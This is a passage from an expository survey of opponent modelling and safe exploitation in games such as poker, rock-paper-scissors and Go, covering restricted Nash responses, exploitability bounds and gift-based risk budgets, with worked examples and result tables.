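Rao finished 4.8 bb/100 ahead, which Billings says was not statistically conclusive, since the standard error over that many hands was about 7 bb/100. Billings later reanalysed the match by comparing both players' decisions with a baseline way of playing the same cards, which removes much of the luck. This cut Rao's estimated advantage to 1.1 bb/100, with a standard error of about 2.5. His adjusted results improved as the match went on, as they would if he were learning, but they don't prove that he had an edge.

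Billings did much better against PsOpti1, winning about 30 bb/100 "after extensive experience". He had helped develop the program, and he thought that beating it by a wide margin required a good understanding of its design. Across all 46,479 hands that humans played against PsOpti1, they lost 5.7 bb/100. After losing a 1,000-hand match, one experienced player said that the bot "has me figured out now", although it did not model its opponents.

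In the second match, in January 2017, a Carnegie Mellon University program called Libratus played four professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018), explain that Libratus had prepared replies to only some bet sizes. In the first two betting rounds, it usually rounded any other bet to a nearby size on its list and replied to that instead. The correct reply to a $150 bet can differ a lot from the correct replies to $100 and $200, so an opponent who finds a badly rounded size can keep using it.

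Libratus used the professionals' bets to find possible holes in its own strategy. Each day it looked at which first-round bet sizes they had used most and how far each was from the nearest size on its list. It chose a few of these sizes, computed replies overnight, and added each reply to its strategy if the computation had converged enough by morning. These repairs were mostly meant to bring the strategy closer to equilibrium, so they would work against any opponent. Brown and Sandholm say Libratus largely avoided exploiting the professionals.

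Libratus won by 14.7 bb/100 over 120,000 hands, but the published result doesn't show how much the overnight repairs contributed, because the program also calculated fresh replies to unfamiliar bets later in each hand. Brown and Sandholm tested fresh replies in a small poker variant, leaving one of three bet sizes off the program's list. When the program rounded the missing bet to a listed size, a worst-case opponent could win 146.5 bb/100, a weakness large enough to turn a winning program into a losing one if an opponent finds it. Calculating a fresh reply reduced this to 11.9 bb/100.

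### Frozen programs in Go

The same thing has happened in Go, where neither player has any hidden information. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary set up circular groups of stones that KataGo misjudged, and won even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack by hand. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training KataGo on examples of the attack, nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender, and replacing the type of neural network. The first two largely stopped the attacks they had trained on, but none of the three withstood new attackers, which won 56%, 42% and 78% of games respectively even when the defended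 programs searched about 65,000 positions per move. The attackers were fixed too, and in the alternating rounds the defenders quickly learned to beat the latest one more than 95% of the time. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defender might do better if it kept updating while an attacker was still learning.

### Measured losses and worst-case losses

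The match results above are all losses to particular opponents, whereas exploitability is how much a strategy would lose to the best possible opponent, whom a player may never meet. Luck aside, a measured loss is therefore only a lower bound on exploitability, and a better opponent may win more.

The poker program PsOpti4 played the same fixed strategy throughout, but its losses varied with the opponent. CFR5, which did not try to exploit it, won 3.6 bb/100. Vexbot, a program that learned during play, took about 80,000 hands in one match to find a winning approach, and then won roughly 3 to 5 bb/100 after adjustment for luck. In other runs it found a much better approach within a few thousand hands. Another learning program, BRPlayer, won 11 bb/100 after 400,000 hands of practice. A frequentist best response won 13.7, and a version that grouped the cards more finely won 16.7. PsOpti4's exploitability,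 the most that any opponent could win from it on average, could be higher than any of these figures.

The counter-strategies could lose far more to a perfect opponent than they lost to the programs they met. The one built to beat PsOpti4 lost at most 23.1 bb/100 to any of those programs. Johanson and colleagues also calculated that, within the simplified game, a perfect opponent could win several hundred bb/100 from a full best response to their model of PsOpti4. To win that much, an opponent would need to know how the counter-strategy plays in every situation, including rare ones. The 23.1 bb/100 loss was to A80, which nobody had designed to beat this counter-strategy, so an exploiter who used that figure to estimate the risk would be too optimistic.

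*Approximate exploitability* gives a similar comparison for Leduc hold'em. A program trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method lost 0.72 chips per hand to a near-equilibrium player. A best response to the program would have won about 2.4 chips per hand, averaged over the two seats.

Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. The same paper compares a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, although almost anyone can beat the second and perhaps nobody has found the line that beats the first. The paper therefore suggests also measuring how much training a learner needs before it can exploit a strategy. The Go defences helped somewhat by that measure, because Tseng and colleagues found that they increased the computing needed for a successful attack.

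## Can a fixed exploit be made robust?

The counter-strategies that lost to unfamiliar opponents were full best responses, which accept any risk for a slightly higher profit. A fixed strategy can take less risk. Keeping it fixed also lets the designer compute and check it in advance, removes the need to detect changes in the opponent, and prevents an opponent from manipulating it by faking a style of play.

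In 2004, McCracken and Bowling, in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, proposed limiting the worst case directly. A strategy is ε-safe if no opponent can push its average payoff more than ε below the value of the game, so its exploitability is at most ε. The player chooses ε and then looks for the ε-safe strategy that earns the most against the opponent model m:

maximise u(x, m) over x, subject to min over y of u(x, y) ≥ v − ε

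At ε = 0, this selects whichever equilibrium strategy does best against the model. If ε is large enough, it selects the ordinary best response.

### A better compromise in rock-paper-scissors

Mixing constant paper into equilibrium play risks ten units for every unit it gains from the 40/30/30 opponent. An ε-safe strategy can halve that ratio by keeping rock at one third and moving probability only from scissors to paper. Mixing does worse because it takes half of paper's extra probability from rock, which beats the scissors that a counter-exploiter would throw.

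The gain against this opponent is 0.1 times the difference between the probabilities of paper and scissors. The probability of paper can exceed that of rock by at most ε, because otherwise an opponent who always plays scissors would win more than ε. Similarly, the probability of rock can exceed that of scissors by at most ε, because otherwise an opponent who always plays paper would win more than ε. The probability of paper can therefore exceed that of scissors by at most 2ε, which limits the gain to 0.2ε. Moving ε of probability from scissors to paper achieves this gain until the probability of scissors reaches zero.

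| Rock / paper / scissors (%) | Earns against 40/30/30 | Worst-case loss | Gain from simple mixing at the same worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 33 / 43 / 23 | 0.020 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 33 / 67 / 0 | 0.067 | 0.33 | 0.033 |
| 17 / 83 / 0 | 0.083 | 0.67 | 0.067 |
| 0 / 100 / 0 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 0.100 |

Each extra unit of gain adds five units of worst-case loss up to 33/67/0, and 20 units beyond it.

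### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, note that McCracken and Bowling's method is too slow for large games, and that researchers had applied it only to rock-paper-scissors. The restricted Nash response finds ε-safe best responses by solving for an equilibrium in a modified game:

1. Make two copies of the game. In one, the opponent must follow the model. In the other, the opponent plays freely.
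2. Before each hand, a chance move picks the copy with the model with probability p. The opponent learns the result but the exploiter doesn't, so the exploiter has to play the same way in both copies.
3. Compute an equilibrium of this larger game. The exploiter's part of it is the restricted Nash response.

At p = 0 the opponent is always free, and the result is ordinary equilibrium play. At p = 1 the opponent always follows the model, and the result is a best response to the model. In between, the free opponent plays the best counter to the exploiter's strategy, so the exploiter has to consider profit and exposure together at every decision. Simple mixing instead computes a best response without considering exposure and an equilibrium without considering the model, then averages the two.

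In the rock-paper-scissors example with p = 0.9, the free opponent throws paper 37% of the time and scissors 63%. The weighted average of this and the 40/30/30 play in the other copy is 36% rock, 31% paper and 33% scissors. Rock and paper each earn about 0.027 against that mix, and scissors loses. The exploiter's equilibrium strategy is 33/67/0, the one at the bend, and it is the same for any p between 5/6 and 20/21. Below that range the exploiter plays the equilibrium of ordinary rock-paper-scissors, and above it the exploiter always plays paper.

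The method works because it maximises p × gain − (1 − p) × exploitability, where gain is what the strategy earns from the model above the value of the game. A strategy with a higher gain and no more exploitability would score higher, so none can exist. Equilibrium play never scores below zero, so the restricted Nash response can't either, which means that

exploitability ≤ gain × p / (1 − p)

*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) proves a version of this bound that allows for approximation errors. A strategy can risk no more than it gains at p = 0.5, and up to nine times its gain at p = 0.9.

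### What the robust strategies won in hold'em

Johanson and colleagues computed restricted Nash responses to the same seven limit hold'em programs they had attacked with best responses. They chose p separately for each target so that each response's exploitability within the simplified game was about 10 bb/100. The table gives the results in bb/100.

| Target | Best response's win | Robust response's win | Robust response's average against the other seven | Its worst result |
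|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 13.7 | 8.5 | 3.7 | −2.3 |
| PsOpti6 | 33.0 | 23.4 | 3.2 | −2.8 |
| A60 | 217.0 | 58.2 | 0.7 | −4.5 |
| A80 | 104.8 | 29.3 | 1.1 | −2.9 |
| S1239 | 10.6 | 11.1 | 5.2 | −2.0 |
| S1399 | 11.8 | 11.2 | 5.0 | −2.4 |
| S2298 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 5.7 | −1.1 |

The robust response to PsOpti4 kept about 60% of the best response's profit and reduced exploitability from several hundred bb/100 to about 10. Against the other seven programs, it won an average of 3.7, while the best response lost an average of 16.7. The safety limit reduced winnings the most against A60 and A80, the two worst players, but even against them the robust responses won six or seven times as much as the near-equilibrium program CFR5. The robust response to S1239 won slightly more than the best response, which is possible because the best response is optimal only against the model in the simplified game.

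Robust responses also transferred better between similar opponents. The robust response built for S1399 beat S1239 by 10.5 bb/100, only 0.6 (about 5%) less than the one built for S1239 itself. With best responses, the equivalent drop was about 30%.

All seven worst results came against CFR5, which did not try to exploit its opponents. These results were well within the 10 bb/100 limit, but they don't show how much a counter-exploiter would have won.

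Johanson and colleagues then let a simple learning rule choose among four counter-strategies during 1,000-hand matches. The player did poorly against two competition programs it had no model of when the four were best responses, but it won more from those programs than a near-equilibrium player did when the four were robust responses. So a player that switches between prepared exploits also benefits when each one is robust.

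*Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot, 2014) plots gain against exploitability for different values of p in four smaller games. Values between 0.5 and 0.8 noticeably increased the gain with little added exploitability. In three of the four games, much of the trade-off occurred at p above 0.97, where the response is almost a pure best response.

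### Trusting the model only where there is data

A single value of p treats every part of the model as equally reliable. Johanson and Bowling tested what happens when this is false, using an overly aggressive program that no strategy in their simplified game could beat by more than 2.8 bb/100. Even with a million observed hands, raising p increased winnings against the model but eventually reduced them against the program itself. With fewer than 100,000 hands, raising p made the response more exploitable and less profitable, and the response did worse than equilibrium play. Observing a million hands of the program playing itself did not help.

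The alternative, the data biased response, gives each situation its own probability that the opponent follows the model, based on n, the number of times the opponent has been seen acting there. In one version, the probability rises linearly from zero to a chosen maximum at ten observations. In another, it is the maximum times n/(n + s), so with s = 1, one observation gives half the maximum and nine give 90% of it. Where there are no observations, the opponent may take any action, and the exploiter prepares for the worst instead of assuming a call.

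Versions that relied fully on the model only after several observations avoided overfitting, even with the maximum set to 1. A version that relied fully on it after one observation still overfitted, so the assumed calls had not been the only cause. With only 100 or 1,000 observed hands, the straight-line version gained very little over equilibrium play, but for any maximum below 1 it also became only marginally more exploitable. It could also use the self-play data to some extent, although it did better with data from an opponent that never folded.

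The n/(n + s) version resembles Ganzfried and Sandholm's use of imaginary hands, but it adds s imaginary observations to each situation and lets a worst-case opponent decide what they were, instead of assuming equilibrium play. (Ten real observations are still not many, since they measure a 50% frequency with a standard error of about 16 percentage points.)

A model that generalises across situations also needs less data. Ponsen and colleagues watched about 20,000 hands each of Poki and Sparbot, the commercial version of PsOpti4, and trained a decision tree on five simple features such as the betting so far. With p fixed at 0.75, their response won 36.9 bb/100 from Poki, with a standard error of about 6, while an equilibrium strategy using the same card grouping won 5.9. Against Sparbot, which was much closer to equilibrium, the improvement was too small to distinguish from luck.

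### Games too large to solve in one piece

All of these methods compute a complete strategy before play begins. In a very large game, a program can instead look a few moves ahead during play and estimate the value of the positions beyond that. Milec and colleagues combined this approach, called depth-limited solving, with the restricted Nash response in 2021. In Leduc hold'em with p = 0.5, exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain. With a well-chosen p, their method could gain more than twice as much as the best equilibrium strategy while remaining almost unexploitable.

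In full two-player no-limit hold'em, a pure best-response version without protection won 177 bb/100 from SlumBot, a program that researchers often use as a benchmark. The protected version is harder to scale because it must keep every earlier part of the game it has solved. Its work grows with the square of the game's length, which rules out long games such as Stratego.

The 2021 method assumes that the opponent plays perfectly beyond the search depth, so it misses mistakes that come later. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, use the opponent model beyond that depth as well. Their simplest test was a 2×2 game of Battleships against an opponent who always shoots at the top-left corner last. Looking one or two moves ahead, the older method earned only the value of the game, 0.25, while the new one hid its ship in that corner and won every time. It found the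 same strategy on a 5×5 board with more than 10⁵⁰ possible courses of play.

In Leduc hold'em, the new method raised winnings from 1.0 to 2.3 per hand against an opponent who played passively in the first betting round and aggressively in the second. Against 1,000 random opponents, winnings rose only from 2.48 to 2.54. These figures are for p = 1, so they measure exploitation without any protection. At lower values of p, the method generally came closer to the ideal trade-off than its predecessor, but it could not produce an unexploitable strategy. It represented the player's later choices with only two very crude strategies.

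### Strategies for opponents who learn slowly

An ε-safe strategy limits what an opponent can win after learning it, but it is chosen without regard to how long the learning takes. In rock-paper-scissors, the ε-safe strategy 33/43/23 gains 0.02 per round and risks 0.10, and by the earlier formula an opponent needs about 100 rounds to distinguish it from equilibrium play. Mixing paper into equilibrium play with weight 0.1 carries the same risk and gains half as much per round, but takes about 300 rounds to detect. It therefore collects about three units before detection, compared with about two for the ε-safe strategy.

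Davis (2015), in *Using Response Functions for Strategy Training and Evaluation*, trained fixed strategies to do well against opponents who learn from limited data. In each training round, a learner samples the current strategy and computes a counter-strategy. The strategy is then adjusted to do better against that counter-strategy, and the learner starts again from nothing. Davis proved that this process converges on the best strategy against the learner, provided the learner never does better with wrong information about its opponent than with correct information. Learners that rely on random samples don't strictly meet this condition, so Davis tested them experimentally.

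In Leduc hold'em, the learner played a set number of practice games against a frozen strategy before the real test. Strategies trained against learners with 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 practice games each did better than equilibrium play against learners with that much practice or less. A learner could exploit one of these strategies only after far more practice than the learners it was trained against.

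The results in limit hold'em were mixed. Against a learner with 10,000 sampled hands, a near-equilibrium strategy won about 7.5 bb/100, and a strategy trained against that learner eventually won more. But a perfect opponent in the simplified game could have won more than 100 bb/100 from the trained strategy, which is more than it would lose by folding every hand. The strategy trained against a learner with 30,000 hands only matched equilibrium play, and the one trained against a learner with 100,000 hands did worse, although it was still improving when training stopped.

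These results contradict the claim that every exploitable fixed strategy must lose to an opponent who learns. But the hold'em learner naively played a full best response to a model built from little data, so the trained strategies probably profited from its overconfidence. A learner that used data biased responses might have been harder to beat.

Davis also compared two hold'em strategies trained in the same simplified game. One minimised its worst-case loss in the full game, and the other was an ordinary equilibrium of the simplified game. The first lost much less to a perfect opponent than the second did, but it lost more to counter-strategies computed in simplified games, even when the simplified game was about twice as large as the training game.

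For an exploiter, the most useful result in the thesis is a generalisation of the restricted Nash response that replaces the perfect free opponent with a learner of limited ability. The resulting strategy earns the most against the opponent model among all strategies that give up no more than a chosen amount against that learner. The experiments didn't test this method, as they only covered strategies trained against learners, with no flawed opponent to exploit.

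### The remaining exposure

The restricted Nash response also applies to an opponent who adapts partway through a match. Suppose the opponent follows the model for a share p of the match, then learns the exploiter's strategy and plays the perfect counter until the end. The exploiter's average result above the value of the game is p × gain − (1 − p) × exploitability. The restricted Nash response maximises this quantity, so it would be the best fixed strategy for such a match if the opponent took the same time to learn every strategy.

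In rock-paper-scissors, p has to exceed 5/6 before deviating from equilibrium is worthwhile. Over 1,000 rounds, only a very mild exploit meets that condition. An opponent would take roughly 1,000 rounds to notice a shift of three percentage points from scissors to paper, but the shift would earn only about six units over the match, compared with 100 units for playing constant paper against an opponent who never learned.

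The hold'em figures are more favorable. The robust response to A80 won 29.3 bb/100 and risked about 10, so it would finish ahead if the opponent took more than a quarter of the match to learn to counter it. For the response to PsOpti4 to finish ahead, the opponent would have to take just over half the match. Since an opponent may need thousands of hands to learn even one uncommon deviation, a robust fixed exploit is a reasonable choice for a short match against a weak player.

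But the 10 bb/100 limit applies only within the simplified game. Davis mentions a hold'em strategy that was computed as an equilibrium of a simplified game, but that a perfect opponent could beat by 28.2 bb/100 in the full game. A robust response computed the same way could have similar weaknesses not included in its stated ε.

Even if the limit holds, it only limits the loss per hand, so losses can keep adding up. A fixed strategy that risks 10 bb/100 can lose 1,000 big blinds over 10,000 hands to an opponent who has learned it. A smaller ε slows the loss, but the exploiter has to change strategy to stop it.

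## How much may an exploiter put at risk?

An exploiter can limit its losses over a whole match, not just per hand, by risking only what the opponent has already given away. Ganzfried and Sandholm showed how in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015). They call an exploiter safe if its expected total over the match never falls below what equilibrium play would guarantee, whatever the opponent does. According to Jeary and Turrini, in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, the two had conjectured in 2011 that no exploiter could meet this standard. An exploiter can in fact meet it if the opponent makes a certain kind of mistake.

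### Gifts

Ganzfried and Sandholm call this kind of mistake a gift. An opponent gives one when it plays a strategy that is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the exploiter. The exploiter can play that equilibrium strategy and earn more than the value of the game on average, without risk. It can then lose the surplus later and still average at least the value of the game.

In Kuhn poker, folding a king to a bet is a gift, meaning an error that loses value against equilibrium play. The nit's errors lose nothing against equilibrium play, so they aren't gifts. A player who risks only what it has gained from gifts can therefore never start bluffing the nit, however profitable those bluffs would be.

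Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts. Every throw averages 0 against equilibrium play, so even an opponent who has thrown rock a thousand times in a row has given nothing away. An exploiter that has played equilibrium throughout those rounds has an expected total of 0. If it then switches to paper, but the rocks were bait and the opponent throws scissors that round and plays equilibrium afterward, the exploiter's expected total ends at −1. The same argument applies to any exploiter's first departure from equilibrium, however small.

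*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) analyzes the risk of exploitation in matching pennies, where one player wins a unit if two coins match and the other wins it if they differ. It measures how far each strategy falls short of what a perfectly informed player would have earned. Against a completely predictable opponent, equilibrium play falls one unit short per round whether the prediction is right or wrong. A full best response does not fall short if the prediction is right, but falls two units short if it is wrong. Between these two strategies, one that falls at most 1 − λ short when the prediction is right must risk falling at least 1 + λ short when it is wrong, so every reduction in the first shortfall adds at least as much to the second.

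### A budget built from gifts

Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule "risk what you've won in expectation" keeps a running budget k, which starts at 0. In each round, the exploiter does two things:

1. Among all strategies with an exploitability of at most k, it plays the one that earns the most against its opponent model.
2. It works out what that strategy earns on average against the action the opponent actually took, subtracts the value of the game, and adds the result to k.

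If x is the exploiter's strategy in round t and a is the opponent's action, the update is

k(t + 1) = k(t) + u(x, a) − v

A strategy with an exploitability of at most k can't average more than k below the value of the game, v, so the budget never becomes negative. After T rounds, the budget equals the exploiter's total expected payoff minus Tv, so that total is at least Tv, as guaranteed.

For example, suppose that only the opponent in rock-paper-scissors may also throw nothing and take a penalty of 0.10 units. The value of the game is still 0, and the exploiter's equilibrium strategy is still to play each throw a third of the time, but throwing nothing gives the exploiter a gift of 0.10. The exploiter believes the opponent favors rock, as in the 40/30/30 example, so it uses a budget of k by moving probability k from scissors to paper.

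| Round | Budget before | Exploiter's rock / paper / scissors (%) | Opponent throws | Actual result | Expected payoff | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 33 / 33 / 33 | Rock | +1 (drew paper) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 33 / 33 / 33 | Nothing | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 33 / 43 / 23 | Rock | −1 (drew scissors) | +0.20 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 33 / 63 / 3 | Paper | 0 (drew paper) | −0.30 | 0 |
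| 5 | 0 | 33 / 33 / 33 | Nothing | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 33 / 43 / 23 | Scissors | +1 (drew rock) | −0.10 | 0 |

In round 3, the exploiter loses a unit but its budget triples, because its strategy was good against rock. Under the rule, the exploiter stakes its whole budget every time, so a single paper or scissors wipes it out. Staking only part of the budget would be just as safe and would make it last longer, but would earn less on average in each round.

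### Why luck must not count

After six rounds the exploiter is 1.2 units ahead and has nothing left to risk. Letting it risk those 1.2 units would break the guarantee, as two rounds of ordinary rock-paper-scissors show. Suppose an exploiter plays equilibrium in round 1 and then risks whatever it has won. A third of the time it wins a unit, switches to constant paper, and loses the unit to an opponent who expects this and throws scissors. A third of the time it ties, plays equilibrium again and averages 0. In the remaining third it loses a unit, which equilibrium play in round 2 doesn't win back on average. Its expected total is −1/3, because the lucky wins it gives back no longer offset its unlucky losses.

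In poker, the deal is another source of luck. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker uses the equilibrium strategy that bets every king and a third of its jacks, and the second player folds a king to a bet. The first player must hold a jack, so the second player loses one chip instead of winning two, a difference of three chips. But this situation arises in only one of 18 hands on average, so the rule adds 3/18, or 1/6, of a chip to the budget.

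This rule is very cautious because, after each hand, it counts only the mistake just observed and treats the opponent as if they would have played perfectly in every other situation. A second player who always folds kings to bets gives away 1/6 of a chip per hand, but the mistake is visible in only one hand in 18, so the budget grows by an average of 1/108 of a chip per hand. The version of the rule that Jeary and Turrini restate also requires the opponent's card to be revealed after every hand. If folded cards stay hidden, being equally cautious would mean assuming that the fold was correct, and the budget wouldn't grow at all.

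### Weaker guarantees

An agent that exploits without gifts has to accept a weaker guarantee. McCracken and Bowling's earlier method, as Jeary and Turrini describe it, adds a small allowance to the budget in each round, for example β/t in round t. With β = 1, the allowances add up to about 7.5 units over 1,000 rounds, or about 0.0075 per round. The average allowance shrinks towards zero over time, so the method is safe only in an endless match.

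*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* (Peters and colleagues, 2011) describes a method that stays above the guaranteed payoff with high probability, though not with certainty. The method estimates a set of strategies that very likely includes the opponent's, and exploits more as it gathers evidence. But if the opponent changes strategy, a set estimated from past play may not include the new one.

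Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule needs an exact equilibrium strategy to fall back on, but programs for large games have only approximations. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the value of the game with the worst-case average payoff of the program's starting strategy. Their guarantee, prime-safety, is that the program's expected total payoff will be no lower than if it had kept its starting strategy against a perfect opponent.

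This also changes what counts as a gift, because the opponent now gives one whenever it fails to punish the starting strategy as hard as possible. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a program that starts with 33/43/23 has a worst case of −0.10 per round. If the opponent throws rock, the program earns 0.20 on average, which counts as a gift of 0.30. The program can therefore build up a budget in a game without true gifts, but only because it was already accepting a possible loss of 0.10 per round.

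Jeary and Turrini tested their version of the rule in a six-card form of Kuhn poker. The program always acted first, and each match lasted 1,000 hands. One opponent played at random throughout, while another played at random for 100 hands and then switched to a best response. The table gives average payoffs per hand for two starting strategies, with and without the rule.

| Starting strategy | Worst case | Random opponent: without → with | Switching opponent: without → with |
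|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium | −0.061 | 0.141 → 0.270 | −0.041 → −0.035 |
| Adapted from the three-card game | −0.098 | 0.036 → 0.481 | −0.085 → −0.047 |

The weaker starting strategy won more from the random opponent, probably because its lower guarantee left it more to risk. One variant saved its budget for a full best response at the end of the match. Against the switching opponent, which had stopped playing badly long before then, this variant did worse than not exploiting at all.

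### Limiting risk during a hand

Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (2022), limit the exploitability of each hand's strategy instead of keeping a budget across hands. Their method, safe exploitation search, starts from a blueprint, a strategy for the whole game computed in advance. When play reaches a later part of the game, the program estimates the opponent's likely cards from the opponent's earlier play in the hand, then recalculates its own strategy from that point. The calculation gives weight α to doing well against those likely cards and 1 − α to improving on the blueprint in the worst case. It assumes the opponent plays perfectly from then on, so it profits only from mistakes the opponent has already made.

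The method guarantees that the new strategy's exploitability is at most

exp(σ*) + 2Δ / [1 − (2τ + 1)α]

where σ* is the least exploitable strategy that still follows the blueprint elsewhere in the game, and Δ measures how far the blueprint is from it. The last quantity, τ, is the largest relative difference between the estimated probability of a hand and its probability for an equilibrium opponent. At α = 0.3 and τ = 0.5, the second term is 2.5 times as large as it would be without exploitation. Once the program considers some hand more than about 2.2 times as likely as it would be at equilibrium, there is no guarantee at all. The protection therefore weakens against badly unbalanced opponents, who are the ones most worth exploiting.

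In practice, safe exploitation search worked well despite errors in its estimates. Liu and colleagues compared it with a version of the restricted Nash response that also recalculates during play but relies on a full model of the opponent's strategy, and gave both methods the same slightly inaccurate estimates. As the exploitation setting went from 0 to 1, exploitability less than doubled with safe exploitation search and rose more than thirtyfold with the other method. At the highest setting, safe exploitation search still made a small profit, while the other method lost heavily.

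In *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that measuring safety against an exact equilibrium is too strict for programs that are exploitable anyway. They propose adaptation safety, which requires only that the adapted strategy be no more exploitable than the blueprint. In their example, the blueprint for rock-paper-scissors is 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors, which loses 0.25 per round to constant scissors. Changing to 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors wins 0.25 per round from the same opponent and keeps exploitability at 0.25.

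Their method, OX-Search, also recalculates during the hand, but it treats safety as a strict condition. Whatever cards the opponent holds at that point, a perfect opponent must do no better against the new strategy than against the blueprint. The program picks the strategy that meets this condition and does best against the opponent's likely cards. Ge and colleagues tested it in Leduc hold'em and in flop hold'em, a larger game that ends after the second betting round of Texas hold'em. OX-Search's exploitability stayed below the blueprint's even when the estimates were poor. It won about as much as safe exploitation search in Leduc and more in flop hold'em.

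Adaptation safety compares only worst cases, so adapting can still turn out worse than keeping the blueprint. If the scissors player in the example switches to paper, the adapted 50/25/25 strategy loses 0.25 per round, while the blueprint would have broken even. The blueprint does worst against scissors, which this opponent no longer plays. If the blueprint is an exact equilibrium, adaptation safety also leaves no room to exploit in rock-paper-scissors.

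### Checking each strategy before playing it

A method published in July 2026 measures the exploitability of each new strategy directly. Li and Huang call it confidence-scheduled restricted responses, or CS-RNR. The user sets a limit on exploitability, which was 0.15 chips per hand in the main Leduc tests. The program starts with equilibrium play and reconsiders its strategy at a few set points, six times in an 800-hand match:

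1. It counts how often the opponent takes each action in 12 groups of similar situations, which gives 30 frequencies to watch.
2. For each frequency, it calculates a confidence sequence, a range that narrows as data arrives. Against a fixed opponent, there is at least a 95% chance that all 30 ranges contain the true frequencies throughout the match. The program treats a frequency as a weakness only if its whole range lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.
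3. It builds a conservative opponent model, which assumes the smallest deviation that the range allows and equilibrium play everywhere else. If equilibrium play raises 10% of the time and the range is 24% to 40%, the model adds 14 points to the opponent's raising frequency.
4. It computes a restricted response to this model, with p taken from a list of seven values between 0 and 0.9. It can move up by at most two values at a time.
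5. Before playing the new strategy, it calculates how much a perfect opponent could win from it in the full game. If the answer is above the limit, the program discards the strategy and stays at or returns to a lower p.

The last step doesn't use the opponent model, so a wrong model can reduce profit but can't raise expected losses above the limit. Li and Huang's earlier experiments with exact models showed why p should vary. Against an opponent who called far too often, p = 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. Against an opponent whose mistakes were milder, low-risk play gained almost nothing.

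In the tests, CS-RNR played 24 fixed Leduc opponents, half with one or two gross blunders and half with small errors throughout the game. One alternative was an all-or-nothing gate, which occasionally tries an exploit and switches to a full best response once the trials prove profitable. The gains below are in chips per hand above equilibrium play, over the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Average gain | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
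|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing gate | 0.034 | 11 of 24 | Not checked |
| Equal mix of best response and equilibrium | 0.227 | 13 of 24 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 of 24 | 0.143 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 13 of 24 | 0.150 |
| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 24 of 24 | 6.11 |

CS-RNR gained 6.2 times as much as the gate, which lost money against three opponents because it kept running losing trials that never produced a conclusive result. The equal mix used the same opponent model as CS-RNR and gained slightly more, but its exploitability was nearly 14 times the limit. The restricted response with a fixed p of 0.5 came close to CS-RNR in both gain and exploitability, so most of the improvement over the gate came from the restricted response itself. The check matters because nobody knows beforehand which p will be safe. In a smaller test, exploitability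 at p = 0.7 exceeded the limit by 65%.

Li and Huang also tested CS-RNR against opponents that tried to exploit it. One recalculated its best response every time CS-RNR changed strategy, and its highest average win in any hand was 0.063 chips, exactly as the check had predicted. The same system without a limit lost 1.79 chips per hand to this opponent. Another opponent played badly as bait and then switched to a best response. It won 0.009 chips per hand from CS-RNR and 1.25 from the version without a limit.

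The limit is the same for every hand, whether or not the opponent has given anything away. With a limit of 0.15 chips per hand, an exploiter could lose up to 120 chips on average over 800 hands. Setting the limit to a budget of accumulated gifts would also protect the whole match, but Li and Huang didn't test this.

### Too little evidence to act

CS-RNR often exploited nothing because it couldn't confirm a weakness in time, which Li and Huang call confirmation starvation. They estimate that the program needs around 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%. An 800-hand match provides only 40 to 155 for each group of situations. In a separate test against the 12 Leduc opponents with small, scattered errors, CS-RNR found something to exploit in one opponent after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000.

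An exploiter may also fail to confirm large mistakes if they are rare. In five-rank Leduc, three opponents blundered only when facing a bet in a rarely reached situation. A best response would have won between 1.30 and 1.39 chips per hand from them, but CS-RNR won nothing in 800 hands.

Part of this delay comes from how the test is designed. A test for a shift from 10% to 28% would need only about 50 observations on average, even with 30 frequencies to watch. CS-RNR needs many more because the size of the deviation isn't known in advance and the range has to clear the 10-point margin. But the final check limits the loss even if CS-RNR is wrong about the opponent, so its safety doesn't require such a demanding test. A less demanding one would sometimes lead it to exploit a weakness that isn't there, but would also let it act much earlier, which could well be worth it in a short match.

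The final check is harder to apply to larger games. Leduc has 288 distinct decision situations, and calculating a strategy's exact exploitability takes about three milliseconds, compared with nearly seven seconds to compute the strategy. Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, according to Jeary and Turrini, far too many to search completely. A program could look for a good counter-strategy instead of the best one, but that gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and enforcing a limit requires an upper bound. Li and Huang name a reliable approximation of this kind as a central goal for future work. OX-Search avoids the calculation by comparing the new strategy with the blueprint, but this doesn't establish how exploitable the blueprint is.

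## How does an agent notice that its exploit has stopped working?

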